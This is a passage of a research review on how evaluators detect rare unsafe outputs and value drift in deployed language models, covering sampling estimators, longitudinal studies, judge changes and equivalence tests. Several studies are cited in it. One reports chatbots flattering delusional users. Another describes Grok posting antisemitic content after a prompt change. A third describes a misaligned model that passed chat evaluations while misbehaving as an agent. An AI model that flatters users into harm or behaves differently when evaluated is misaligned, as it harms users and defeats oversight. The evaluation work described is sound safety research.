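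In practice the ratios are never all equal. The ratio for an answer is a product over its tokens, so a 5% difference at each of 100 tokens changes it by a factor of about 130. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* how unequal ratios can make estimates fail. If the unsafe copy rarely produces a kind of violation that makes up much of the original model's rate, most samples will not contain it, and the estimate will usually be too low. When a sample contains one, its very large weight can dominate the estimate.

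Angell and colleagues make the unsafe copy by steering, adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it toward harmful answers. To keep the ratios stable, they also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

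Their experiments also show how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. The next table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer from each of three of these models.

| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
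| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |

Yang and colleagues instead created the unsafe copy by changing the model's weights. They trained it with a signal that rewards progress toward the event, so they needed no examples of the event. For one family of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. However, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a doubling.

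Comparing two versions takes many more samples, and the unsafe copy must cover the kinds of violations each version commits. An evaluator with access to both versions' weights could sample answers once from a shared unsafe copy, then reweight them using each version's probabilities. The two estimates would then share much of their noise. Neither study tests this approach. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so they suit developers and users of open models better than outside evaluators of closed ones. If a judge decides what counts as a violation, its false positives still enter the estimate.

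### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A one-in-a-million event can be the result of six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening once the previous one has happened. If each step's probability were estimated from 1,000 independent samples, the product of the six estimates would have a standard error of about 23% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million samples to be as precise.

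*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to unfinished answers. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem to be heading toward a violation. The method makes 50 copies from those two and keeps 50 from the other 98. Each suspicious copy now has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each of the others 0.98/50. The original model then continues all 100, and the method can repeat the sorting several times. If five of the suspicious copies end in a violation and no others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

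Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers look suspicious. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the method sorts these answers, so a poor signal only makes the estimate noisier. Because every token comes from the original model, an evaluator can reuse the answers if she changes the definition of a violation. The method is promising for comparing versions because a signal that works less well on the new version would not by itself create a false rise. The evaluator would still need to repeat the procedure on each version to measure how noisy the estimate is.

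*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a small model's internal activity instead of its text. The method starts from typical patterns of activity and moves in steps toward patterns that produce the target token. This avoids the need to find an input that triggers the event, but it requires an assumption about how the activity is distributed.

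Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on how one scores the errors. The score that Wu and Hilton used is undefined when an estimate is zero, which happened often with importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu replace it with a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both counted about equally, their method was the best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, a method from Wu and Hilton's paper did better because it tends to overestimate. That method splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombines parts from different patterns, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

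A cautious overestimate may be acceptable in a safety audit of one model, but it distorts comparisons. The overestimation was greatest for the rarest events, so if a violation became more common, the estimates would tend to understate the rise.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for violating answers to a prompt and add up their exact probabilities. The true violation rate is at least this total, even if the search misses some violating answers. For the question "What are the best ways to rob a bank?", a search limited to about 1,000 tokens showed that a small Llama model's rate was at least 1 in 750,000 at one temperature setting. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found no violations and could only show that the rate was below 10%.

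To prove a rise, an evaluator would have to show that the new version's lower bound exceeds an upper bound for the old version, and upper bounds still come from ordinary sampling. A higher lower bound alone may only mean that the second search happened to find more of the violating answers. With access to token probabilities, an evaluator could take a fixed list of violating answers and compute how likely each version is to give one of them. This comparison has no sampling noise, but it misses a rise in violations worded differently from those on the list.

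### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how large the risk becomes when a model receives far more questions than anyone can test. They measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Using a result from extreme value theory, they then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

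Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions, so the riskiest of 10,000 questions would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

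Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with questions asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Using 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, were too low 72% of the time.

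Forecasts for two versions could therefore reveal a very large rise but not a doubling. They also mainly describe the riskiest questions, so they could miss a small rise spread over all questions. The method assumes that future questions will resemble the tested ones, and this assumption fails if users adapt their requests to a new version. But sampling questions from real use has an advantage over searching for the most effective prompts, because Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice.

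## What have repeated measurements of real models found?

Several research groups have repeatedly asked deployed models the same value-laden questions over weeks or months, and they keep finding changes in the answers. Some changes were sudden and unannounced, while others were small and slow. The studies differ most in how well they measured how much an unchanged model's answers vary, and few corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

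The data are hard to replace because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, a researcher can't go back to find out what ChatGPT told voters last month. She has to rely on answers collected at the time.

An early and much-cited study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported substantial changes. Critics replied that part of the result came from how the answers were formatted. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its programs, and the study counted these programs as failing to run even if the code inside was correct. Measurements from only two dates also can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual; later studies measured much more often.

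### Noise from two runs on the same day

Vasilyev (2026) collected 16,500 judgments between 13 September and 12 October 2026 for *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. He tested five configurations through their ordinary chat interfaces, namely Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each configuration scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5. It did this twice a day, in two back-to-back runs, each in a new temporary chat.

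Vasilyev used the second run to estimate noise. A service is unlikely to change within a few minutes, so differences between the two runs come almost entirely from randomness in the answers. The absolute difference, averaged across actions, was 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and 0.55 for Mistral. Absolute differences never cancel out, so even an unchanged model gets a positive average.

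In every configuration, answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points. This could be an effect of item order rather than drift, because Vasilyev shuffled the items each day and used the same order for both of that day's runs. For example, a chatbot might score an action +2 when it comes right after a disastrous one and +3 otherwise. Its two runs on the same day would agree, but its Monday and Tuesday scores could differ by a full point even though the model is the same.

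Vasilyev thinks the order is the most likely cause. One more day of news is very unlikely to change the verdict on a law from 2010, and the jump appeared in all five configurations. He acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing. If each run had used a different order, the same-day noise would have included the effect of order.

The difference between consecutive days is therefore a fairer estimate of the noise. For the four configurations other than Mistral, answers on the actions differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than after one day. Most pairs of configurations differed more than that on the same day, by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching chatbots usually changed a judgment more than waiting 25 days did.

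Mistral's difference between days rose steadily with the gap between them, from 0.67 points for consecutive days to about 1.0 for days far apart. Most of this rise came from a single step after day 14. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days straddles that step, compared with 10 of the 20 pairs ten days apart and every pair at least 16 days apart. Averaging over all pairs made the step look like a gradual rise, but a plot of daily averages shows the step clearly.

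### Three changes behind unchanged names

The Mistral step coincided with the company moving Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September. The new interface renamed one option and, a day later, dropped another. The comments on the actions grew from 31 characters to 90, and the average confidence in the action scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale of 1 to 5. The scores also moved closer to zero, from an average size of 3.20 to 2.50. On five of the eight measures that Vasilyev compared, the daily values after the switch were either all higher or all lower than those before it. Of the 145 million ways to choose 14 of the 30 days, at most two separate a measure's values this completely.

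#### Six days of Claude Sonnet 5

The change in Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to see. Vasilyev asked the model every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. He left out one later day on which it gave both answers and compared the six days with the other 23.

| Measure | "August" days | "January" days | p-value |
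|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments (characters) | 82.5 | 71.0 | below 0.0001 |
| How contested the reforms are (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.78 | below 0.0001 |
| Score of the reforms (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.67 | 0.0004 |
| Actions scored zero | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.0203 |

The p-values come from an exact permutation test. For the reform scores, it works like this:

1. Average the scores of each day over the 15 reforms and both runs, which leaves 29 numbers.
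2. Subtract the average of the 23 "January" days from that of the six "August" days. The gap is −0.26.
3. List every way to pick six days out of 29. There are 475,020.
4. Compute the gap for each choice and count those at least as large in either direction.

A p-value of 0.0004 means that about 190 of the 475,020 choices produce a gap as large as the real one. That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.07 points for the gap, so the comparison could reliably detect a change of about 0.2 points in the reform scores.

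Vasilyev was right to shuffle whole days, since all the answers from one day share an order and perhaps a server. But the test still assumes that the days are interchangeable. If each day resembles the one before, six clustered days will differ from the rest more often than six days picked at random, and the p-value will be too small. A stricter test would shift the same pattern of days along the month, wrapping round at the end, but with only 29 positions its p-value could never fall below 1/29, or 0.034. Day 10, in the middle of the episode, is better evidence against a slow fluctuation. The model's reported month was January again that day, and the comments and contestedness ratings returned to their usual levels. The comments and ratings moved away from those levels again on day 11.

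Vasilyev reports six comparisons for Sonnet but no correction for multiple comparisons. Under Holm's method, the results in the first three rows of the table remain statistically significant, but the result for the share of zeros does not. The same three would remain significant even if he had tried twenty measures.

The table omits two comparisons, the average size of the action scores and the model's confidence in them, neither of which changed significantly. An evaluator who tracked only those two measures would have missed the episode, although the model was writing longer comments and rating the reforms lower. Vasilyev concludes that the service was probably running a different model or configuration under the same name. It is less clear whether its values differed, because the model was prompted to base its scores on evidence, and one with more recent training data could give different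 scores while holding the same values.

#### A week of neutral answers from Claude Opus 5

On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 judged actions markedly more neutrally at both settings. The share of actions scored zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Words expressing doubt, such as "uncertain", became about twice as common in the comments. The model's reported cutoff and the length of its comments stayed the same, so the change was detectable only in its judgments. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev found no documented cause.

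Here Vasilyev had picked the unusual days by looking at the scores. A permutation test on the lowest five of thirty days would give a p-value of about 1 in 140,000 even if the data were pure noise, so he instead compared all nine days before the release with the 21 days from it onwards. Four of those nine days were ordinary, which weakens the contrast, but 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level, and nine did after a Bonferroni correction. These nine results are not independent, because scores in the two settings rose and fell almost together (a correlation of 0.93). The test also compares two unbroken blocks of days, so it has the same weakness as the Sonnet test if neighbouring days resemble each other.

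### When several models change on the same day

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, found similar steps two years earlier. They queried 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024, with 573 questions in 22 versions each. The answers to some questions should change with the campaign, while the answers to others, such as how the election process works, should stay the same. A further 32 questions came from benchmarks unrelated to elections. The answers that should be stable serve as a control, because a shift in them suggests a change in the system.

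The curves for models without internet access show steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October step has a known cause. That step appears only in GPT-4o, when OpenAI pointed that name to a newer version.

The step on 3 September appears in several Claude and GPT models. After it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often opened with an apology when asked to predict the vote, even though the researchers were requesting a fixed version. Cen and colleagues leave the cause open. Two competitors are unlikely to change their models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' software is a serious possibility. Their queries to a third company, Perplexity, also moved to a different model on that date. A same-model comparison could have shown whether the software was responsible. For example, the researchers could have run an open model with stored weights through the same software every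 day.

The measure Cen and colleagues used also makes some steps hard to see. They turned each answer into an embedding and computed its distance from the average embedding for that question over the whole period. If a model switches from one stable answer to another exactly halfway through, the average lies midway between the two, and the distance is the same before and after. The study's midpoint was 17 September, so the curves probably understate the step of 24 September. Measuring distance from the answers in the first two weeks would avoid this problem.

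The bands around the curves show how much the questions differ, and Cen and colleagues note that they are not confidence intervals. This makes it hard to tell how small a step the study could have detected. To save money, the researchers also cut every answer off after 128 tokens, and the models with internet access often used those tokens to restate the question. The online version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more stable than the offline one, probably because so many of its answers were cut off before they addressed the question.

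*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has a stronger control. It reports on a fixed version of a model, with reasoning switched off, whose moral judgments depended partly on how a question was asked. One component of this bias halved within seven weeks, while a related component was unchanged to three decimal places. A fault in the data collection would probably have affected both.

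The same paper measured noise by sending identical prompts again. Claude's answers agreed with its earlier ones 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while a GPT model's agreed only 85.6% of the time after a few days. Agreement of 90% would therefore be a warning sign for Claude but better than usual for the GPT model. When repeats are weeks apart, some of the disagreement may be drift, and counting it as noise would make small changes harder to detect.

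### A reversal within two months

The largest reported change under one API name comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, a language model plays a trusting user who is drifting into conspiracy theories or mania and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. Graders mark the chatbot's harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and its protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rate the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

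In early October 2025 the researchers tested the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 model and compared the results with those from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour had outweighed protective behaviour about ten to one in August, but by October protective behaviour was well ahead. The endpoint's name had not changed, but according to OpenAI's documentation it points to whatever snapshot ChatGPT is currently using.

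Each conversation counts as one observation, so the comparison has 14 observations per date. In October, the human graders' harmful-behaviour score for GPT-5 averaged 1.95 per turn, with a standard error of 0.65. If the August scores were equally noisy, an unpaired comparison could reliably detect only a change of about 2.7 or more, which is larger than the October average. It could detect a complete reversal but could easily miss a 50% rise.

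GPT-4o, the control, was tested the same way on both dates and scored about the same each time, which is some evidence against a fault in the procedure. But its harmful-behaviour score averaged 12.7 with a standard error of 1.48, so a change of up to about 6 points could have gone unnoticed. The evidence is stronger for protective behaviour, where the scores varied much less.

Kirgis and colleagues also ran the October test in the chat interface, copying each message by hand. GPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. An evaluator who monitors only the API could therefore report a change that chat users never see.

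### Slow political drift

Gradual change is harder to establish than a sudden change because the evaluator has no clear before and after to compare. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged.

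Weekly measurement makes such a small drift easier to detect. Suppose each weekly average has a standard error of 2 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing only the first and last weeks would reliably detect a shift of about 8 points, while fitting a straight line to all 36 weeks would reliably detect a shift of about 3 points.

That gain depends on the noise in one week being unrelated to the noise in the next, and on the drift being roughly a straight line. Nogueira and colleagues found that the shifts often coincided with new releases, so the series moves more in steps than along a line. The number of weeks then matters less than the number of releases. If a company released four versions and each moved a little, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight by chance. The data may still show clearly that this year's version answers further to the right than last year's, but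 they are weak evidence that the next version will move further right again.

The study also reports larger shifts for some topics and models. Twelve topics and three providers give 36 trends, so claims about single topics need a correction for multiple tests.

*“Turning Right”?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT from more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on two political axes. Newer versions stayed in the libertarian left but had moved significantly to the right. Because every run used the same questions, the result is solid for that questionnaire and less so for political values in general. Vasilyev cites earlier work in which models' positions on forced-choice questions changed once they could answer freely. Studies of ideological drift also usually assume that the language of the test makes no difference, as Levy Yeyati,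 Ciappa and Onofri (2026) observe in *Same Model, Different Politics?*

Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) examines moral values in 14 models. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so comparing every pair with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0005 for each comparison.

### Stances during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained open Llama and Qwen models themselves, so they could measure the models during training. Outside observers can measure a model only after its developer has finished with it. The researchers asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality toward the topic, and the researchers averaged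 these probabilities for each topic.

They define drift magnitude as the change in the average probability of a stance between two points in training. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before this probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

The first stage studied was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and it changed stances quickly. On immigration, a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became 38 percentage points more neutral, with a drift time of 0.09. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became 15 points more supportive. The results differed because 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

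The next stage was preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization on standard data sets changes values little. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, for three training algorithms.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
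| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Two of the three climate change figures are larger than the 15-point change that Alpaca produced on immigration, which the paper treats as a real effect. The DPO figures also hide movement in both directions. On climate change, support barely rose, but neutral answers fell by 10 points and opposition rose by 10.

Fifty questions per topic are too few to tell whether the smaller changes are real. If the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, a test of this size reliably detects only average changes of about 12 points or more. There are also 99 comparisons for each model and data set, because the tests cover 11 topics, three stances and three algorithms.

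Drift time needs even more care because it depends on the noise. Suppose support stays at 40% throughout training and the measured values vary between 37% and 43%, with an interval of 10 points either way. The first measurement is already within the interval of the highest one, so the drift time is close to zero although nothing has drifted. Bhatia and colleagues read the short drift times in preference optimization as a sign that changes came early. Where the drift is small, the short times may only reflect wide intervals, and asking fewer questions would shorten them further by widening the intervals.

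To find out why preference optimization had changed so little, the researchers built a data set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against. Standard data sets rarely contain this contrast, because the better and worse answers usually take the same stance and differ in style. When training rewarded the supportive answers, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, which penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, left it unchanged.

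## What does an alarm, or the lack of one, establish?

An alarm means that two sets of scores differ more than they usually would if the model had not changed. Before concluding that the model's values have changed, the evaluator has to rule out chance and several other causes. The lack of an alarm is evidence of stability only if the test would have detected a change large enough to matter.

### How many alarms are true?

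Suppose a developer tests 100 updates, five of which have shifted a value. With 80% power, the tests detect four of the five. With a 5% false alarm rate, they also flag about five of the 95 updates that did not shift it, so fewer than half of the alarms are true. The share of true alarms depends heavily on how often updates shift the value.

| Updates out of 100 that shift the value | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
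|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 14% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 46% |
| 20 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 50 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 94% |

These shares are averages over weak and strong alarms. Suppose five updates in 100 lower the aligned rate, each by 2.8 standard errors. A measured fall of 2 standard errors then has a 22% chance of being real, and one of 4 standard errors has a 99% chance.

A second, independent test of each alarm also helps. If it has the same power and false alarm rate, it would confirm 3.2 of the 4 true alarms and only about 0.2 of the false ones, so 93% of confirmed alarms would be true. An alarm that the second test fails to confirm still has a 15% chance of being real, three times the chance that an untested update has drifted.

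### Real changes with other causes

In 2025, changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions twice changed its behaviour on the social network X. On May 14 someone altered its system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement from its developer, xAI, printed by VentureBeat. Newsday (2025) reported that the bot kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. On July 7 an update to related code restored outdated instructions, and the bot praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that this update was live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology, in which the Grok team described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". An evaluator who tested the bot once a week at a random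 time would have had about a 10% chance of testing it during those 16 hours.

Faulty servers can also change a model's answers. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the bugs affecting Sonnet 4 lasted from August 5 to September 4. If a fault like this lowered the aligned rate by 25 points on 16% of requests, the average would fall by 4 points, which could easily be mistaken for mild value drift. Asking each item many times may help distinguish the two, because a routing fault should affect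 a few answers to every item, while drift often affects some items much more than others.

A change in answer length can lower scores too. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company removed the instruction four days after introducing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other problems from the same period, a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The problems affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad decline. A length limit could also lower scores on an honesty test if the model left out caveats that the judge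 expected.

### When the judge has changed

A new version of the judge can cause an alarm even if the answers have not changed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

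Dedicated classifiers also change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the models on a well-known benchmark with a newer version of the toxicity classifier Perspective API, and the ranking of the models changed. Richter and colleagues later used Perspective API in their betting tests.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new judge can differ from the old one, each with its own remedy.

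| What changed | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Scores shift, but answers keep their order | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Priorities | Some answers swap places in the ranking | Rescore the old answers |
| Resolution | Nearly all answers get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The worst case in Zhang and Yang's experiments was an update to a Mistral model that was scoring 300 research proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 checks on a fixed set of examples before relying on a new judge.

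Alongside the main monitor, an evaluator can also run Li's continuous check of the judge against human-labelled answers. If this check raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon after, Li's rule attributes the drift to the judge. The rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a new judge version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt. It also attributes the drift to the judge when both the judge and the monitored model have changed, so the evaluator still has to rescore the answers to find out whether the model has changed too.

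### Following up an alarm

An evaluator can separate most of these causes in five steps:

1. Repeat the measurement with the same items and settings, on another day and preferably on another server.
2. Test both versions on fresh items.
3. Run a same-model comparison to check for faults in the procedure.
4. Have the current judge rescore the old answers, mixed with the new ones and without version labels.
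5. Report the size of the change on the fresh items, with its confidence interval.

If the repeat test shows no change, the alarm may have been false, or the cause may have gone away, as it did when xAI withdrew the July update. The evaluator can then learn more only from the answers she saved.

Fresh items need baseline answers from the old version, which she can't collect if the provider has retired it. She can prepare by asking each version more items than she needs for monitoring and keeping the extra answers in reserve.

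Rescoring old answers with the current judge shows how much of a change in score comes from the judge. Suppose a model's honesty score was 90% in March and is 84% in June. If the June judge gives the March answers 87%, half of the 6-point fall is due to the judge. Kaplan recommends keeping every answer, which also lets an evaluator apply a better judge later.

#### Why the first estimate tends to shrink

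With a standard error of 3 points, a test flags only measured changes of about 6 points or more. If honesty has really fallen by 3 points, the test detects the fall 17% of the time, and only when noise makes it look at least about twice as large. In those cases the measured fall averages 7.5 points, two and a half times the true one. The exaggeration is much smaller when power is high. If the true fall is 8.4 points, the test detects it 80% of the time, and the measured fall then averages about 9.5 points.

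Kaplan's estimate of the fall on self-interest also shrank on new items, but his first interval, about 7 to 30 points, included the second estimate.

An evaluator who plans the follow-up around the first estimate will collect too little data. If she chooses just enough items to detect a fall of 7.5 points 80% of the time, she has a 20% chance of detecting the true fall of 3 points. She should also leave the first result out of the final estimate, because averaging it in would bring back part of the exaggeration.

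### "Not significant" is not "unchanged"

In the example with 100 updates, 91 produce no alarm, and one of those 91 has shifted the value. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of a shift from 5% to about 1%. With 20% power instead of 80%, it would lower the chance only to about 4%. An evaluator who wants to claim that nothing important has changed needs a test designed to support that claim.

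An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as some margin, and looks for evidence against that assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, the first test checks whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the second does the same for a rise. The evaluator concludes that the change is smaller than 5 points only if both p-values are at most 0.05. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

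Here are two invented results with the same measured change:

| | Precise test | Imprecise test |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change (points) | −1 | −1 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| p-value for no change | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| p-value for a fall of 5 points or more | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| p-value for a rise of 5 points or more | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 90% interval | −3.5 to +1.5 | −5.9 to +3.9 |
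| Conclusion | Change smaller than 5 points | Undecided |

Neither result is significant in an ordinary test, and the imprecise one has the higher p-value. An evaluator who took a high p-value as evidence of stability would therefore trust the less precise measurement more. A change can also be significant but smaller than the margin. For example, a fall of 2 points with a standard error of 0.7 is significant, but its 90% interval runs only from −3.2 to −0.8.

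With the variances from the earlier worked case and five answers per item, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 150 items to succeed 80% of the time if average honesty has not changed. If it has fallen by 2 points, the test needs about 300, because the true change is then only 3 points from the edge of the margin.

Kaplan reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice and the copy trained on correct advice scored within 3 points of each other on self-interest, not counting differences between servers. For the Llama copies trained on correct advice, 30 items were too few to rule out a drift of 5 points.

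Sunkavalli tested whether each of five judge updates changed agreement with human scores by less than 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. None passed. For four updates, the 90% interval for the change excluded zero, which is evidence of a real change. For the fifth, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, so the data established neither a change nor equivalence.

A betting test with a tolerance for small changes instead starts by assuming that the change is within the tolerance, so the change may be larger even if the test raises no alarm. For example, a one-sided test at the 5% level for falls of more than 5 points, with a standard error of 3, would miss a true fall of 8 points about three times in four.

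### Who sets the margin, and what errors cost

A wider margin makes an equivalence test easier to pass, so a developer who wants to release an update has a reason to choose a wide one. Someone who answers for the harm, such as a safety team, a customer or a regulator, is better placed to set the margin, and should do so before anyone sees the results. Sunkavalli registered the margin of 0.02 in advance. Kaplan planned his experiments with a margin of 5 points but acknowledges that he did not formally fix it before the measurements.

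The right margin also depends on the value. If a model gives misaligned answers to 10% of ordinary honesty questions, a 5-point margin allows that share to grow by half. The same margin would allow a violation that occurs once in 1,000 answers to become about 50 times as common. The margin should apply to the total change since an approved baseline, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed.

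How readily a test raises an alarm should depend on the losses its errors would cause. Suppose again that 5% of updates lower the aligned rate, each by 2.8 standard errors, and that the developer tests only for falls. The next table gives the error rates that minimise the expected loss.

| Cost of a missed drift, relative to a false alarm | Best false alarm rate | Share of drifts missed |
|---|---|---|
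| Equal | 0.7% | 36% |
| 10 times | 5% | 12% |
| 100 times | 21% | 2% |

The conventional 5% false alarm rate is about right here if missing a drift is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a few hours of reading transcripts and a miss means releasing a model that helps with dangerous requests, the developer should accept many more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 21%, she would have to follow up about 20 harmless updates in every 100. With more data, she could reduce both kinds of error. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, raising the power from 80% to 95% takes about 66% more items.

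### What more data cannot fix

A test applies only to the configurations it covers. Asking more questions with reasoning on would never have revealed the drift that Kaplan's 75% copy showed with reasoning off. Claude Code's memory bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, which helps explain why Anthropic took over a week to find its cause. Kaplan also describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat evaluations but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

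Scores near the ceiling can hide a change in a model's tendency to give aligned answers. Suppose an update reduces the odds of an aligned answer on every item by the same factor of 2.7. The aligned rate would fall from 50% to 27% on one item, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% on an easier one. With enough data, an evaluator who uses only easy items could detect the 0.2-point fall, but she would also pass the model in an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. She needs harder items, on which the model's answers have room to change.

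A judge's blind spots cause a similar problem, and Kaplan notes that a change entirely within a blind spot is undetectable. A judge that gives almost every answer the same score, like the updated Mistral model, would even produce a narrow interval around zero and easily pass an equivalence test. The evaluator can check for this by adding answers with known violations and seeing whether the judge's scores fall. She should repeat the check when the style of the answers changes, because *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the cases change.

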